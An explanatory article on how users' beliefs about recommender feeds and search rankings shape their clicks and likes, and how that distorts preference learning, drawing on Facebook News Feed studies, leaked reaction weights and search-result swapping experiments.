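# Users' beliefs about how recommender algorithms and AI assistants respond to them, and what those beliefs do to feedback

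## Why a click depends on what the user thinks it will do

Recommender systems, search engines and AI chat assistants all adjust their output to the people who use them. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for someone, such as the posts in a social media feed or the next song on a music service. The companies that run these systems seldom ask people directly what they want. They mostly infer it from recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. A *preference learner* is any system that infers preferences, whether from behaviour or ratings.

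A user who suspects that watching a video to the end will bring twenty more like it may swipe away early, even while enjoying it. Researchers call a user's informal theory of how a system works and what it does with their behaviour a *folk theory*. The part of a folk theory that matters most for preference learning is the user's prediction of how the system's later output will change after a given action. This prediction is the user's *dynamics belief*, from "dynamics", the engineers' word for the rules by which actions change a situation. The *true response* is how the later output actually changes.

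Users see the feed but not the code, so their beliefs about how the system responds to a click can be very wrong, and they can only act on those beliefs. A log of clicks therefore reflects both what people want and what they think clicking does. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Many studies describe what users believe, but *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a paper on how users shape their feeds, notes that few connect those beliefs with the feedback mechanisms the platforms run.

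### What happens to a click

*Explicit feedback* is an evaluation that a user gives, such as a star rating, a thumbs-down or a press on "Not interested". *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as a click, a skip or *dwell time* (how long someone stays on an item). Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, because people produce it just by using the service.

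The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, so outsiders can trace the effects of a click further than on most platforms. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version and found that the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the feed. A model then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each post. In the notes to a later version, X (2026) lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, sharing, dwelling on the post, pressing "not interested" and blocking the author. Each action has a weight, which is positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks and reports. The software multiplies each probability by the action's weight, adds up the results for each post and ranks posts mainly by the total.

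A like affects ranking indirectly in this design. It is added to the user's engagement history, which shifts the estimated probabilities for later posts, and the weights turn those probabilities into an order. For a long time outsiders could see the list of actions but not the weights. Bekavac and Mayer counted thirty weights in the 2025 code, all set to zero by default, with the working values kept elsewhere. X published working values on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it.

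Even with that number, users can't know what copying a link will do to their own feed. The weight multiplies the estimated probability that the user will copy a link, but it doesn't determine how much one copied link changes that estimate for the next post. Someone who reads the news story and starts copying links to get forty times more of a topic has formed a dynamics belief from a good source, but that belief may well be false.

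Other companies publish less detail. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes a similar ranking by predicted engagement. TikTok (2023) says that finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest and that living in the same country as the video's maker is a weak one, but it gives no figures.

A search engine ranks pages largely by how well they match a query. Its operator can also log which results people click and how soon they come back to the list. A result that many people open and stay on seems more relevant than one they pass over. Engineers can use these logs to train or test the ranking.

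Feedback to a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can change its answers in two ways. Developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or choices between two answers, fit a model that predicts which answers people prefer, and train the assistant to give answers that score well. Any effect usually appears in a later version, for all users. Personalization is faster and affects only one user. The software stores facts or instructions from earlier conversations and adds them to the text from which the assistant produces its next answer. A user who corrects an assistant may expect either or both of these effects, and has little way to check whether they happen.

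### Why designers assume that the item explains the reaction

Most preference learners rely on an assumption called *exogeneity*, that a person's reaction to an item depends on the person and the item, not on the algorithm that served it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, illustrate it with a skipped video on YouTube. If the assumption holds, the viewer would have skipped the video whichever algorithm recommended it, so YouTube can attribute the skip to the viewer's taste and recommend accordingly. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of AI stand-ins for human research participants, describes platforms as still commonly treating engagement with an item as a sign of its value to the user.

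The assumption lets a company combine reactions collected under last year's algorithm with those collected under this year's, and train next year's algorithm on both. Without it, the company would have to model what each user believes about the system, which ordinary logs do not record.

TikTok says the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". If users followed this advice, the assumption would be true. But the same page explains that finishing a long video counts for a lot and that tapping "Not Interested" affects later recommendations, which is the information users need to start steering the feed.

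Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules had marked as true interests. For a model trained on the survey answers, the figure was 63.2%.

Users' theories about the feed don't explain that whole gap. People also watch out of habit, or leave a good video because their bus has arrived. Survey answers are also explicit feedback, so users who think their answers will change the feed could adjust them to influence it. Still, the figures show that behaviour is a weak enough guide to interest that users' beliefs could explain part of the gap.

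### Strategic users and misinformed users

A *naive user* responds to each item for its own sake and ignores effects on later output. A *strategic user* chooses actions partly for their expected effect on later output, a behaviour called *strategization*. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), which tested for this behaviour with a custom music player, gives the example of a Spotify listener who ignores a "guilty pleasure" song for fear of getting too many like it. A TikTok user can do the opposite and heart a video they did not enjoy because they want more from its maker. Some people may occasionally ignore recommendations on purpose so that the system does not pull their opinions too far, as modelled in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025).

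A user's clicks can depend on their beliefs about the system even when those beliefs are correct. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry describe a film service that has only three models of a viewer: one who clicks only on horror, one who clicks only on comedy, and one who clicks on anything. Suppose a viewer likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If they click on every film they like, the service sees clicks on both genres and classifies them as someone who clicks on anything. It then fills half the feed with horror and half with comedy, and the viewer likes half of what appears (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5). If they instead skip the few comedies they like, the service classifies them as someone who clicks only on horror, 99% of the feed is horror, and they like about four films in five.

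The service also benefits, because it gets more clicks. But its record of the viewer is wrong about comedy, and a company that used the record to predict behaviour under a new algorithm could make serious errors.

Real users can also be right about how an algorithm will respond to them. When Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, the formula gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the algorithm what they don't want. A user who followed that advice was being strategic and, as far as the formula shows, was right about the effect.

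A *misinformed user* holds a dynamics belief that differs from how the system actually responds. They give *misinformed feedback*, meaning feedback shaped by the mistaken belief, only when they act on that belief. For example, a user who believes that every like brings many similar posts may not think about this while scrolling and may keep liking whatever they enjoy, in which case the belief doesn't affect the data.

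Theoretical work has mostly not studied users who lack full knowledge of the algorithm. Cen and colleagues assume that strategic users have this knowledge, concede that the assumption is strong, and expect the distortions to get worse when it doesn't hold.

### A model of the choice

A little algebra keeps preference and belief apart. Let V be how much better it seems to the user to take an action, such as pressing "like", than to leave it:

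V = u + n × w

Here u is the immediate value of the action, n is the number of later items that the user believes the action will bring, and w is the value to the user of each of those items, negative if the user would rather not have them. The chance that the user acts rises with V according to the logistic rule:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

The rule gives 50% when V is zero and moves towards 0% or 100% as V becomes strongly negative or positive. It allows for whim and inattention, since people usually choose the option that seems better to them but sometimes don't. For a naive user, the term n × w drops out.

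Together, u and w represent the user's *genuine preference*, meaning how much they value the present item and the possible later outputs. The user's dynamics belief is n, which can be wrong without any change in what they want.

AI researchers have methods that apply this kind of rule in reverse. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a record of someone's actions and searches for the goals, written as numerical rewards, that would make those actions most probable. It normally assumes that the person knows how the environment responds to each action.

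Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, dropped the assumption that people know what their actions will do. They use the same kind of choice rule, extended to many options and long chains of consequences. They point out that people misjudge even familiar surroundings, and tend, for example, to ignore or underrate inertia when they predict the path of a thrown object. When a person acts sensibly on false beliefs, an observer who assumes those beliefs are true will see the actions as clumsy or perverse, and standard inverse reinforcement learning will infer the wrong rewards. A feed is surely harder to understand than a thrown object, so the problem should be worse there.

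### The cat video

Cen and colleagues use the example of a user who enjoys a cat video but fears that showing interest will fill the feed with cats. Some invented numbers illustrate what can go wrong. Pressing "like" is worth 0.5 in itself, because the user enjoyed the video and is glad to say so. Each further cat video is worth −0.1, because it replaces something the user would rather see. The user believes that a like brings ten more cat videos, but it actually brings one.

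A user can enjoy an item and still want fewer like it. Meta has seen this on Facebook, where some users like a post and then use the "Show Less" control. On a service with only a like button, users have to express both judgements with the same press.

The table gives the result for the user just described and for two others with identical tastes.

| User | Later cat videos in the calculation | V | Chance of a like |
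|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | 0.5 | 62% |
| Strategic, with a true belief | 1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 60% |
| Strategic, with a false belief | 10 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 38% |

Looking ahead makes almost no difference here when the forecast is right, but the false forecast lowers the chance of a like from 60% to 38%.

Suppose a preference learner assumes that users are naive and counts a missing like as a dislike. Over many such videos, it records a like rate of 38%. Inverting the logistic rule gives a V of about −0.5, and because the learner has no term for later videos, it attributes all of this to the user's opinion of the video. The correct figure is +0.5, so the estimate has the wrong sign, and more data of the same kind will only increase the learner's confidence in it.

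Allowing for users who look ahead barely helps if the learner also makes the usual assumption that users know the true response. Even with the correct value of −0.1 for each later video, the learner would assume that the user expected one more cat video, attribute −0.1 of the total to that video, and put the value of the like itself at −0.4.

The harm to the user also depends on the true response. If the platform actually sent ten more cat videos, the like rate would still be 38%, and the learner that assumes naive users would still misjudge the video. The cleverer learner would judge it correctly, attributing −1.0 to the ten later videos and +0.5 to the like itself. The user would have chosen well, giving up 0.5 to avoid a loss of 1.0. When a like brings only one more video, the user gives up 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.1.

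## Facebook's News Feed: the first studies of what users believed

The user in the cat example knows that a like changes the feed and is wrong only about how much. In 2013, many Facebook users did not know that software was choosing which posts they saw. Facebook launched its News Feed, the list of posts that people see when they open the service, in 2006. The software shows only some of what a user's friends and followed pages have posted.

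### Friends who seemed to have gone quiet

For *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users aged 18 to 64 in and around Champaign, Illinois. The study ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked participants whether a public story shared by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feeds. Twenty-five (62.5%) thought it would, because they believed the feed contained every story from their friends. If they missed one, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

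The researchers then used a program called FeedVis to show participants what Facebook had left out. One column held everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other held only the stories in their News Feed. Eleven of the 25 discovered they had misjudged friends who never appeared in their feed. Seven had assumed these friends did not post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and some had concluded that a friend did not feel close enough to share with them.

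Mistakes like these can affect feedback even though the user isn't trying to steer the feed. Nobody can like a hidden post, and someone who thinks a friend has drifted away has less reason to visit that friend's page. A preference learner that treats this silence as lack of interest will then be more likely to hide the friend's posts. After finding a hidden post from a friend who seemed to need support, one participant said they would have replied if they had seen it.

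FeedVis also gave the researchers a record of users' preferences that didn't depend on what users believed the like button did. It grouped friends by whether Facebook rarely, sometimes or mostly showed their posts, and participants could move friends between groups. On average they moved 43% of their friends, whereas they moved only 17% of a sample of stories between "shown" and "hidden". The figures aren't quite comparable, since three groups leave more room for disagreement than two, but Facebook seems to have been worse at judging which friends people wanted to see than which individual stories.

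The other 15 participants already knew about the filter. Most of them had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Those who knew used Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for those who didn't. The two groups did not differ noticeably in how many years they had been members.

That gap in use matters for preference learning because heavy users supply more of the data. By those averages, the 15 people who knew about the filter made about 70% of the group's daily visits, though a few very heavy users pull the figure up and the sample of 40 people is small. Even so, people with theories about the algorithm may account for a much larger share of the behaviour in a platform's logs than of its users.

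### Ten theories of the feed

As participants explored FeedVis, they explained aloud how they thought the feed worked. Eslami and colleagues found ten folk theories in these explanations and published them in *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016). Quartz illustrated the theories with quotes from participants in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

| Theory | What its holders believed |
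|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Interacting more with a friend brings more of that friend's posts |
| Control panel | Hiding posts and changing settings alters what appears |
| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Facebook treats text, photos and videos differently |
| Original content | A photo that someone uploads travels further than one they reshare |
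| Narcissus | People with something in common, such as a rugby club, see more of each other |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly can crowd out the others |
| Fresh blood | New friends appear more |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing, and nobody can work out how it does it |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of a friend's posts |

Several of these theories are about how many people see a post, so they are more useful to someone writing posts than to someone reading them. Only the first two give readers a clear way to change their own feeds, and participants used only those two when the researchers asked how they would do that. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of a way.

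The interface affected what people believed. FeedVis had what the researchers call "seams", visible hints of how the filtering worked, and users who saw them quickly developed theories and made plans based on those theories. That is encouraging for designers who want people to understand a feed. It also means some of the ten theories may have been minutes old when the researchers recorded them, so the list is a poor guide to how many people were acting on each theory at home.

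Rader and Gray (2015) surveyed people about whether they thought the News Feed showed them every post their friends created, and analysed the written answers. Some respondents described specific mechanisms, such as Facebook trying to pick relevant or popular posts. As Felaco (2025) summarises in *Making Sense of Algorithm*, Rader and Gray also described a feedback loop in which people's engagement shapes what the system shows them, and that experience changes how they engage next. A user who likes a friend's photo and then sees more of that friend may conclude that the like caused the change, and start liking posts to influence the feed.

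### Liking a post to keep a friend

The personal engagement theory can lead people to like more posts or fewer. One participant in the 2015 study sometimes avoided interacting with people so that their posts would stop appearing. A participant whose habit gave the 2016 paper its title liked posts they enjoyed, then hid them to cancel the expected effect of the like, because they didn't want to hear about the subject all the time.

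Eslami and colleagues emailed their participants two to six months after the sessions, and 30 replied. Twenty-one said they had started to manipulate what they saw, mainly through settings or by interacting differently with friends, which ten had done. Some had become choosier about liking posts because of the consequences for their feeds. A few liked more posts than before, including ones they didn't want to comment on, so that the friends who posted them would keep appearing.

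In the model from the previous section, suppose a friend's holiday photo is slightly dull, so that liking it has an immediate value of −0.2. The user believes that a like will bring five more posts from this friend, each worth 0.1. Then V = −0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the chance of a like is 57%, compared with 45% for a naive user. A preference learner can correctly infer from the like that the user wants to see this friend, but not that the user enjoys holiday photos.

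Facebook's own account suggests that it drew something like the second conclusion. Krug (2016) said in a company announcement, *What the Reactions Launch Means for News Feed*, that Facebook took a like to mean that the user wanted more of "that type of post". Participants who already knew about the filter had mostly noticed that interacting with a friend also brought more of that friend's posts. So the personal engagement theory was probably right about the direction of the effect, but not necessarily about its size, since by then Facebook's ranking used close to 100,000 factors.

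The follow-up is weak evidence of how much people's behaviour changed. The researchers had no control group and relied on participants' reports rather than logs of their likes. Their email gave "I 'like' more posts now" as an example of a possible change, which may have prompted some of the answers. The follow-up does show that the same belief can lead some people to like more posts and others to like fewer, so a company could not correct for it by assuming that everyone likes too much or too little.

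Researchers could rarely check such beliefs against the real system. Eslami and colleagues cite an exception from earlier work by Morris. Some Facebook users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures, but the pictures were prominent because they were popular with other users. The people who blocked their friends were annoyed by a ranking decision, but the record of the block shows only that they did not want to hear from a particular woman.

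### Operational and abstract theories

Many beliefs about algorithms are too vague to help users decide what to click. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, distinguish two kinds of belief. An *operational theory* includes some criterion by which the algorithm chooses posts, such as popularity. An *abstract theory* is a general expectation that the algorithm will do something, often something bad. The personal engagement theory is operational, and its criterion is the user's own behaviour.

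In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported, wrongly according to the paper, that Twitter would replace its newest-first timeline with one ordered by relevance to each user. People protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The researchers collected 102,827 English-language tweets from five days of protest, classified 10,050 by hand and trained software to classify the rest.

Only 23% of the hand-coded tweets expressed any theory of the algorithm. About 69% of those theories were abstract expectations that the algorithm would ruin the timeline or turn Twitter into Facebook. Another 717 tweets contained an operational theory, usually that Twitter would favour popular posts or whatever it wanted people to see. Only 181 of these, under 2% of all the hand-coded tweets, contained a theory that Twitter would choose posts by some measure of the individual user, such as clicks or the strength of their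 ties to others.

A dynamics belief about one's own clicks would belong to that last group. The low figure may understate how many Twitter users had such beliefs, since people complaining in 140 characters about a change that hadn't happened had little reason to explain them. But it is a reason for caution when a survey finds that most people "have a theory" of an algorithm, because someone who thinks that algorithms ruin everything may still click exactly as a naive user would.

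For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25, in and around a Midwestern university, about Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. When a participant mentioned a factor, the interviewers wrote it on a card. They then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose who would see their posts. Finally, they added cards with factors from earlier research and invited the participant to change the arrangement.

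Nearly nine in ten participants drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined it with outside sources such as friends or the press. Some inferences from experience were ingenious. One participant noticed a button for seeing less of a type of content and reasoned that the content of posts must affect their ranking. Another thought his brother's Instagram recommendations mixed cats with wrestling because the brother had once liked a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. In the terms of the cat example, he believed that n was very large.

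The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories to be malleable and eight to be rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant presented a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer challenged it. Another tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing the extra cards. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations, and one rejected every new card.

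Some of that flexibility may have been politeness towards the interviewer. If the flexibility was real, a preference learner that estimates one fixed belief for each user would go wrong whenever a friend or a news story changed that belief. The study also focused on who would see participants' posts, rather than on how liking a post affects one's own feed. The interviewers had no accurate model of the platforms, so they could not say which theories were true.

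French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected and analysed metaphors for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds in three studies, the largest with 3,375 people. A metaphor can show whether someone trusts a feed, but not how many more posts they expect to see as a result of a like.

### The angry reaction

In one case, leaked documents show unusually clearly how the ranking actually worked. In February 2016 Facebook added five reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Krug, a product manager there, announced that the company would initially treat any of them the same way as a like, taking it to mean that the user wanted more posts of that type. Fortune (2016) pointed out that this included anger.

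A year later, Facebook said reactions would affect ranking slightly more than likes. It had found that reactions were an even stronger sign that someone wanted to see a post, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now ranks your ❤️️’s above your ?’s* (2017). This reasoning is plausible, because a reaction required a long press, while a like was the default and showed little about how interested someone was.

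Facebook kept its later ranking weights private until the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents. Metz (2021) reported on the documents for CNN in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. In early 2018 Facebook began ranking with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which gave a post points for how people interacted with it. A like earned 1 point and any reaction earned 5. A "significant" comment, which could be as short as about five words, earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

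Before that adjustment, 100 angry faces earned a post as many points as 500 likes. A short comment calling the post a disgrace earned it as many points as six angry faces. The table tracks the angry reaction through the changes that Facebook announced or the documents describe.

| Date | What an angry reaction counted for |
|---|---|
| February 2016 | The same as a like |
| February 2017 | Slightly more than a like |
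| Early 2018 | 5 points, against 1 for a like |
| By September 2020 | 1.5 points |
| About 1 October 2020 | Nothing |

A user in 2018 might have pressed "angry" hoping to see fewer such posts. Suppose each of these posts is worth −0.1 to them and the press has no value in itself. If they believe that a press will remove five posts from their feed, n is −5, V is 0.5 and they press 62% of the time. If a press actually brings five more, a user who knew this would have a V of −0.5 and press 38% of the time. The user in the cat example was wrong only about the size of the effect, but this user is wrong about its direction, so every press makes the feed worse by adding more posts that anger them.

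It is unclear how many people held this belief. The documents that Metz describes detail Facebook's weights but not what users expected an angry face to do. Some people surely pressed it in sympathy with a friend who had posted about an injustice, and were happy to see more posts like it. Others were showing their disapproval to other readers without thinking about the ranking. Facebook would have misread their reactions too, but those reactions were not misinformed feedback, because no belief about later output influenced them.

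Facebook's staff knew that the meaning of a reaction could vary. In December 2019, when all the reactions still had equal weight, an employee warned that people in Myanmar saw a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. The following year the company cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, as part of changes meant to capture "more useful interactions". The choice of zero was partly about appearances, since according to a July 2020 document, the team had discussed with communications staff whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. So the final weight is no better than the first as an estimate of what an angry reaction reveals about someone's preferences.

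People who posted for a living had a stronger reason to work out the formula. An internal note from April 2019 reported complaints from European political parties that Facebook was rewarding provocative content. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative. The party had an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for its tone. But if the estimate is roughly right, professional users had formed a dynamics belief about other people's feeds and changed their posts to suit it.

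Ordinary users had much less information. DeVito (2021) notes that a folk theory that worked once may not work again, because platforms keep changing and give few signs of when or how. Someone who remembered Krug's 2016 announcement would have underestimated the effect of an angry reaction in 2018. By the end of 2020, they would have been avoiding the angry reaction even though it no longer counted.

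### Awareness in 2025

The 62.5% figure is from 2013 and should not be used as an estimate for today. In recent interviews, people tend to know that an algorithm is at work and to have views about how to handle it. For *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, Prenga and Horneber (2025) interviewed 20 active Instagram users of various ages and nationalities. They added a "controllable" theory to an existing list of folk theories because users believed they could influence or manage their algorithm.

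Felaco studied 50 Italian TikTok users aged 18 to 26, a generation that deliberately trains its short-video feeds. The researchers left the word "algorithm" out of the scenarios they showed participants so as not to suggest the answer. Unexpected recommendations had made people more aware of the system, much as lopsided feeds had made some Facebook users aware of theirs a decade earlier.

Neither study can show what share of the public is aware. Older research that Felaco reviews found large gaps. Many people in Norway reported little or no awareness of algorithms, and younger, male and better-educated users generally knew more. Felaco's participants were young and mostly well educated, and they volunteered after seeing a call on a research assistant's TikTok account, so TikTok's recommender probably influenced who was in the sample.

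## Search engines: clicks made on trust in the ranking

Most people who use a search engine believe that the best results come first. "The best ones are at the top," a student says in The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007). *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, reports that a representative survey published in 2012 found that American internet users generally regarded search results as accurate and trustworthy.

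Trust in the ranking concerns the list already on the screen, not what a click will do to later lists, so it is not a dynamics belief. It still affects feedback, because searchers have to decide whether to click before they see the page, using only its position and its *snippet* (the title, address and short extract in the list). In the earlier choice model, a high position raises the searcher's estimate of u, the immediate value of the click, and n is not involved.

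Users' trust in a search engine can distort click data even when the engine deserves that trust. Suppose an engine ranks a page first on the basis of a shaky estimate, and people click on it because it is first. Their clicks mostly repeat the estimate, though they look like independent support for it, and a ranker trained on them relearns its own earlier ordering. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, warned that a page with some early popularity could stay at the top this way, whatever its merits.

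### Secretly reordering the results

Researchers can't tell from click logs alone how many clicks on the first result come from trust in the ranking, because a good engine also puts better pages higher. They can separate the effect of trust from that of page quality by changing the order of the results without telling the searchers.

In the first phase of a study at Cornell University, 34 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, while a camera tracked their eyes (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005, *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*). They looked at the snippets for the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first result far more often.

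In the second phase, 22 more students answered the same questions while software altered Google's results pages before the students saw them. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The researchers asked afterwards, and none of the students had suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the snippets by how promising they looked.

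The table counts the searches in which someone clicked just one of the top two results. "First" and "second" are the positions the searcher saw.

| Judges' opinion | Normal order: clicks on first, second | Top two swapped: clicks on first, second |
|---|---|---|
| First is more relevant | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| Equally relevant | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |
| Second is more relevant | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |

When the judges thought the two results were equally relevant, students chose the first result 20 times out of 24. They chose the second result 9 times out of 24 when it was better and twice out of 36 when it was worse, so content mattered too. The counts are small, and the researchers' test treated each click as independent, although each student searched many times. But the pattern held after the swap, so the first result's advantage can't come only from Google having put a better page there.

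Students who saw the reversed page looked further down it and clicked less often per search. Their average click was on the fourth result, while the average for the normal order was between the second and third.

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) also reports that students favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. The Cornell Daily Sun gives average viewing times of 6.5 seconds for the normal order, 5.8 for the swapped one and 10.9 for the reversed one. Joachims told the newspaper that the first link still got the most clicks in both altered orders. Like the 2005 study, the 2007 one had 22 Cornell undergraduates, ten questions and the same three conditions, and its authors include all five from the 2005 paper. It probably reports the same sessions, so it shouldn't count as a second experiment.

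In an independent study in Dublin, Keane and colleagues gave 30 science undergraduates 16 questions about computing and an imitation of Google that showed some lists of results in the normal order and others in reverse. Google's top result got 70% of first clicks when it was listed first but only 10% when it was listed last. Google's tenth result got 2% when it was listed last and 41% when it was listed first.

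Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the Cornell design with 25 students in Germany in April 2016. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks when it was shown first, 55% when it was second and 50% when it was last. Position affected clicks, but relevance had a much stronger effect.

These results may not mean that people had become less trusting, although the study's title suggests it. Most of the students were taking library and information courses, which may have taught them to search more carefully. They also rated the snippets themselves after each search, and some may have given high ratings to results they had already chosen. Half of their tasks asked for a particular web page, which a searcher can often recognise from its snippet wherever it appears. This may also explain why the top result did so much better at the bottom of the page in Germany than in Dublin.

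### Trust or stopping early

People might click on the first result without trusting the engine. Keane and colleagues suggest that users *satisfice*, taking the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. They cite earlier work by two members of the team that found a similar bias when the results appeared as simple text lists.

Over all searches, the Cornell students looked at the top two snippets about equally often. But when they clicked on the first result, they had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time. In the other cases, the eye tracking doesn't show whether they trusted Google to put the best page first or stopped because they had seen something adequate.

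*Position bias* is the general advantage results get from ranking high. *Trust bias* is the part that remains after someone has read the snippet, when they judge a result more favourably because it is high on the page. Despite the name, experiments only partly support trust as the cause. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that earlier studies had not directly tested whether people click on high results because they find them more trustworthy.

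Keane and colleagues also asked 14 other students to rank shuffled results, and the students' average rankings agreed closely with Google's. Someone who clicked on the first result without thinking would therefore usually have done well. An engineer training a ranker has to correct for the extra clicks whether they come from trust or haste, but only clicks made on trust would be feedback shaped by a belief about the system.

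### Treating a click as a comparison

Joachims and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no change to the results page. If someone clicks on a result after passing over a higher one, the engine records that they preferred the lower result. For example, if a person clicks on the first, third and fifth results, the engine records that they preferred the third to the second, and the fifth to the second and the fourth. It records no preference from the click on the first result, because the person skipped nothing to reach it.

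This method counts a click only when the searcher has gone against the engine's order, which removes the clicks that trust could most easily explain. In the first phase, the preferences matched the judges' 81% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results.

Because of the same restriction, the rule can produce evidence that a lower result should move up, but never that the current order is right. A ranker trained on these preferences tends to reverse the order unless engineers add some other safeguard, according to *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016).

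Comparing a clicked result with the unclicked one just below it would produce evidence for the current order, but it would also count clicks made on trust in the ranking. The 2005 study found that this rule matched the judges 84% of the time in the first phase, but someone who always clicked on the first link without reading anything would have scored 62%, because Google's order was good. When the researchers reversed the results, the rule matched the judges only 70% of the time.

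### Weighting clicks by position

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel instead keep every click and give more weight to those on results that people seldom see. They start from a simple model:

P(click) = θ × r

Here θ is the chance that the searcher reads the snippet at a given position, and r is the chance that the result is relevant. Each click is divided by θ, so if everyone reads the first snippet but only half read the fifth, a click on the fifth counts twice as much as a click on the first. This is called *inverse propensity weighting*, where "propensity" means the chance of observing the person's judgement.

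The engine can estimate θ by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. Suppose a page gets clicks in 40% of searches when it is first and 10% when it is fifth. Its relevance has not changed, so under this model people read the fifth snippet a quarter as often as the first. The engine needs only these ratios to set the weights, so it doesn't need eye-tracking data.

The researchers tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The chance of reading a snippet lower in the ranking fell to about 12% of its value at the top. They then trained two rankers on 21 days of ordinary clicks, one with the weights and one without, and mixed their results to see which ranker's links people chose. The weighted ranker won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

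In simulations, the unweighted ranker barely improved with more clicks. As with the cat video, more data can't correct a bias that every observation shares. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on complete, error-free relevance ratings. With little data it did worse, because a few heavily weighted clicks could dominate the result.

The experiments can interfere even less with the ranking. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (2006), Radlinski and Joachims had already described a small change to the order of results that removes the effect of presentation under certain assumptions. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) requires no new swaps. Companies often run several rankers, which can put the same page in different positions, so the existing logs already contain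 something close to a swapping experiment.

### Adding trust to the model

The simple model assumes that position matters only because people don't read everything. It has no place for someone who reads an irrelevant snippet and clicks anyway because it is first. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added this possibility:

P(click) = θ × [a × r + b × (1 − r)]

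After reading a snippet, the searcher clicks with probability a if the result is relevant and b if it is not. Both probabilities can vary with position. If a is 1 and b is 0, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference this makes. Page A is ranked first, where every searcher reads the snippet and, when the result is irrelevant, half of them click anyway. Page B is ranked fourth, where half of searchers read the snippet and, when the result is irrelevant, 10% of those readers click. At both positions, everyone who reads the snippet of a relevant result clicks. Page B is relevant more often, so it should rank higher.

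| | Page A, first | Page B, fourth |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being relevant | 30% | 50% |
| Click rate | 65% | 27.5% |
| Click rate divided by θ | 65% | 55% |
| After the correction by Agarwal and colleagues | 43% | 50% |
| After subtracting the clicks due to trust | 30% | 50% |

Page A's click rate is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, and page B's is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.275. Dividing by θ corrects for the people who never read page B's snippet, but it raises page B's rate only to 0.55. Page A stays ahead because more than half of its clicks come from people for whom it is irrelevant.

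Agarwal and colleagues also multiply by a / (a + b), the chance that a clicked result is relevant if half of all results are. This puts page B ahead, but it overestimates page A, which is relevant less than half the time. The error can reverse the order. If page A were relevant to 10% of searchers and page B to 20%, the correction would give 37% for page A and 25% for page B.

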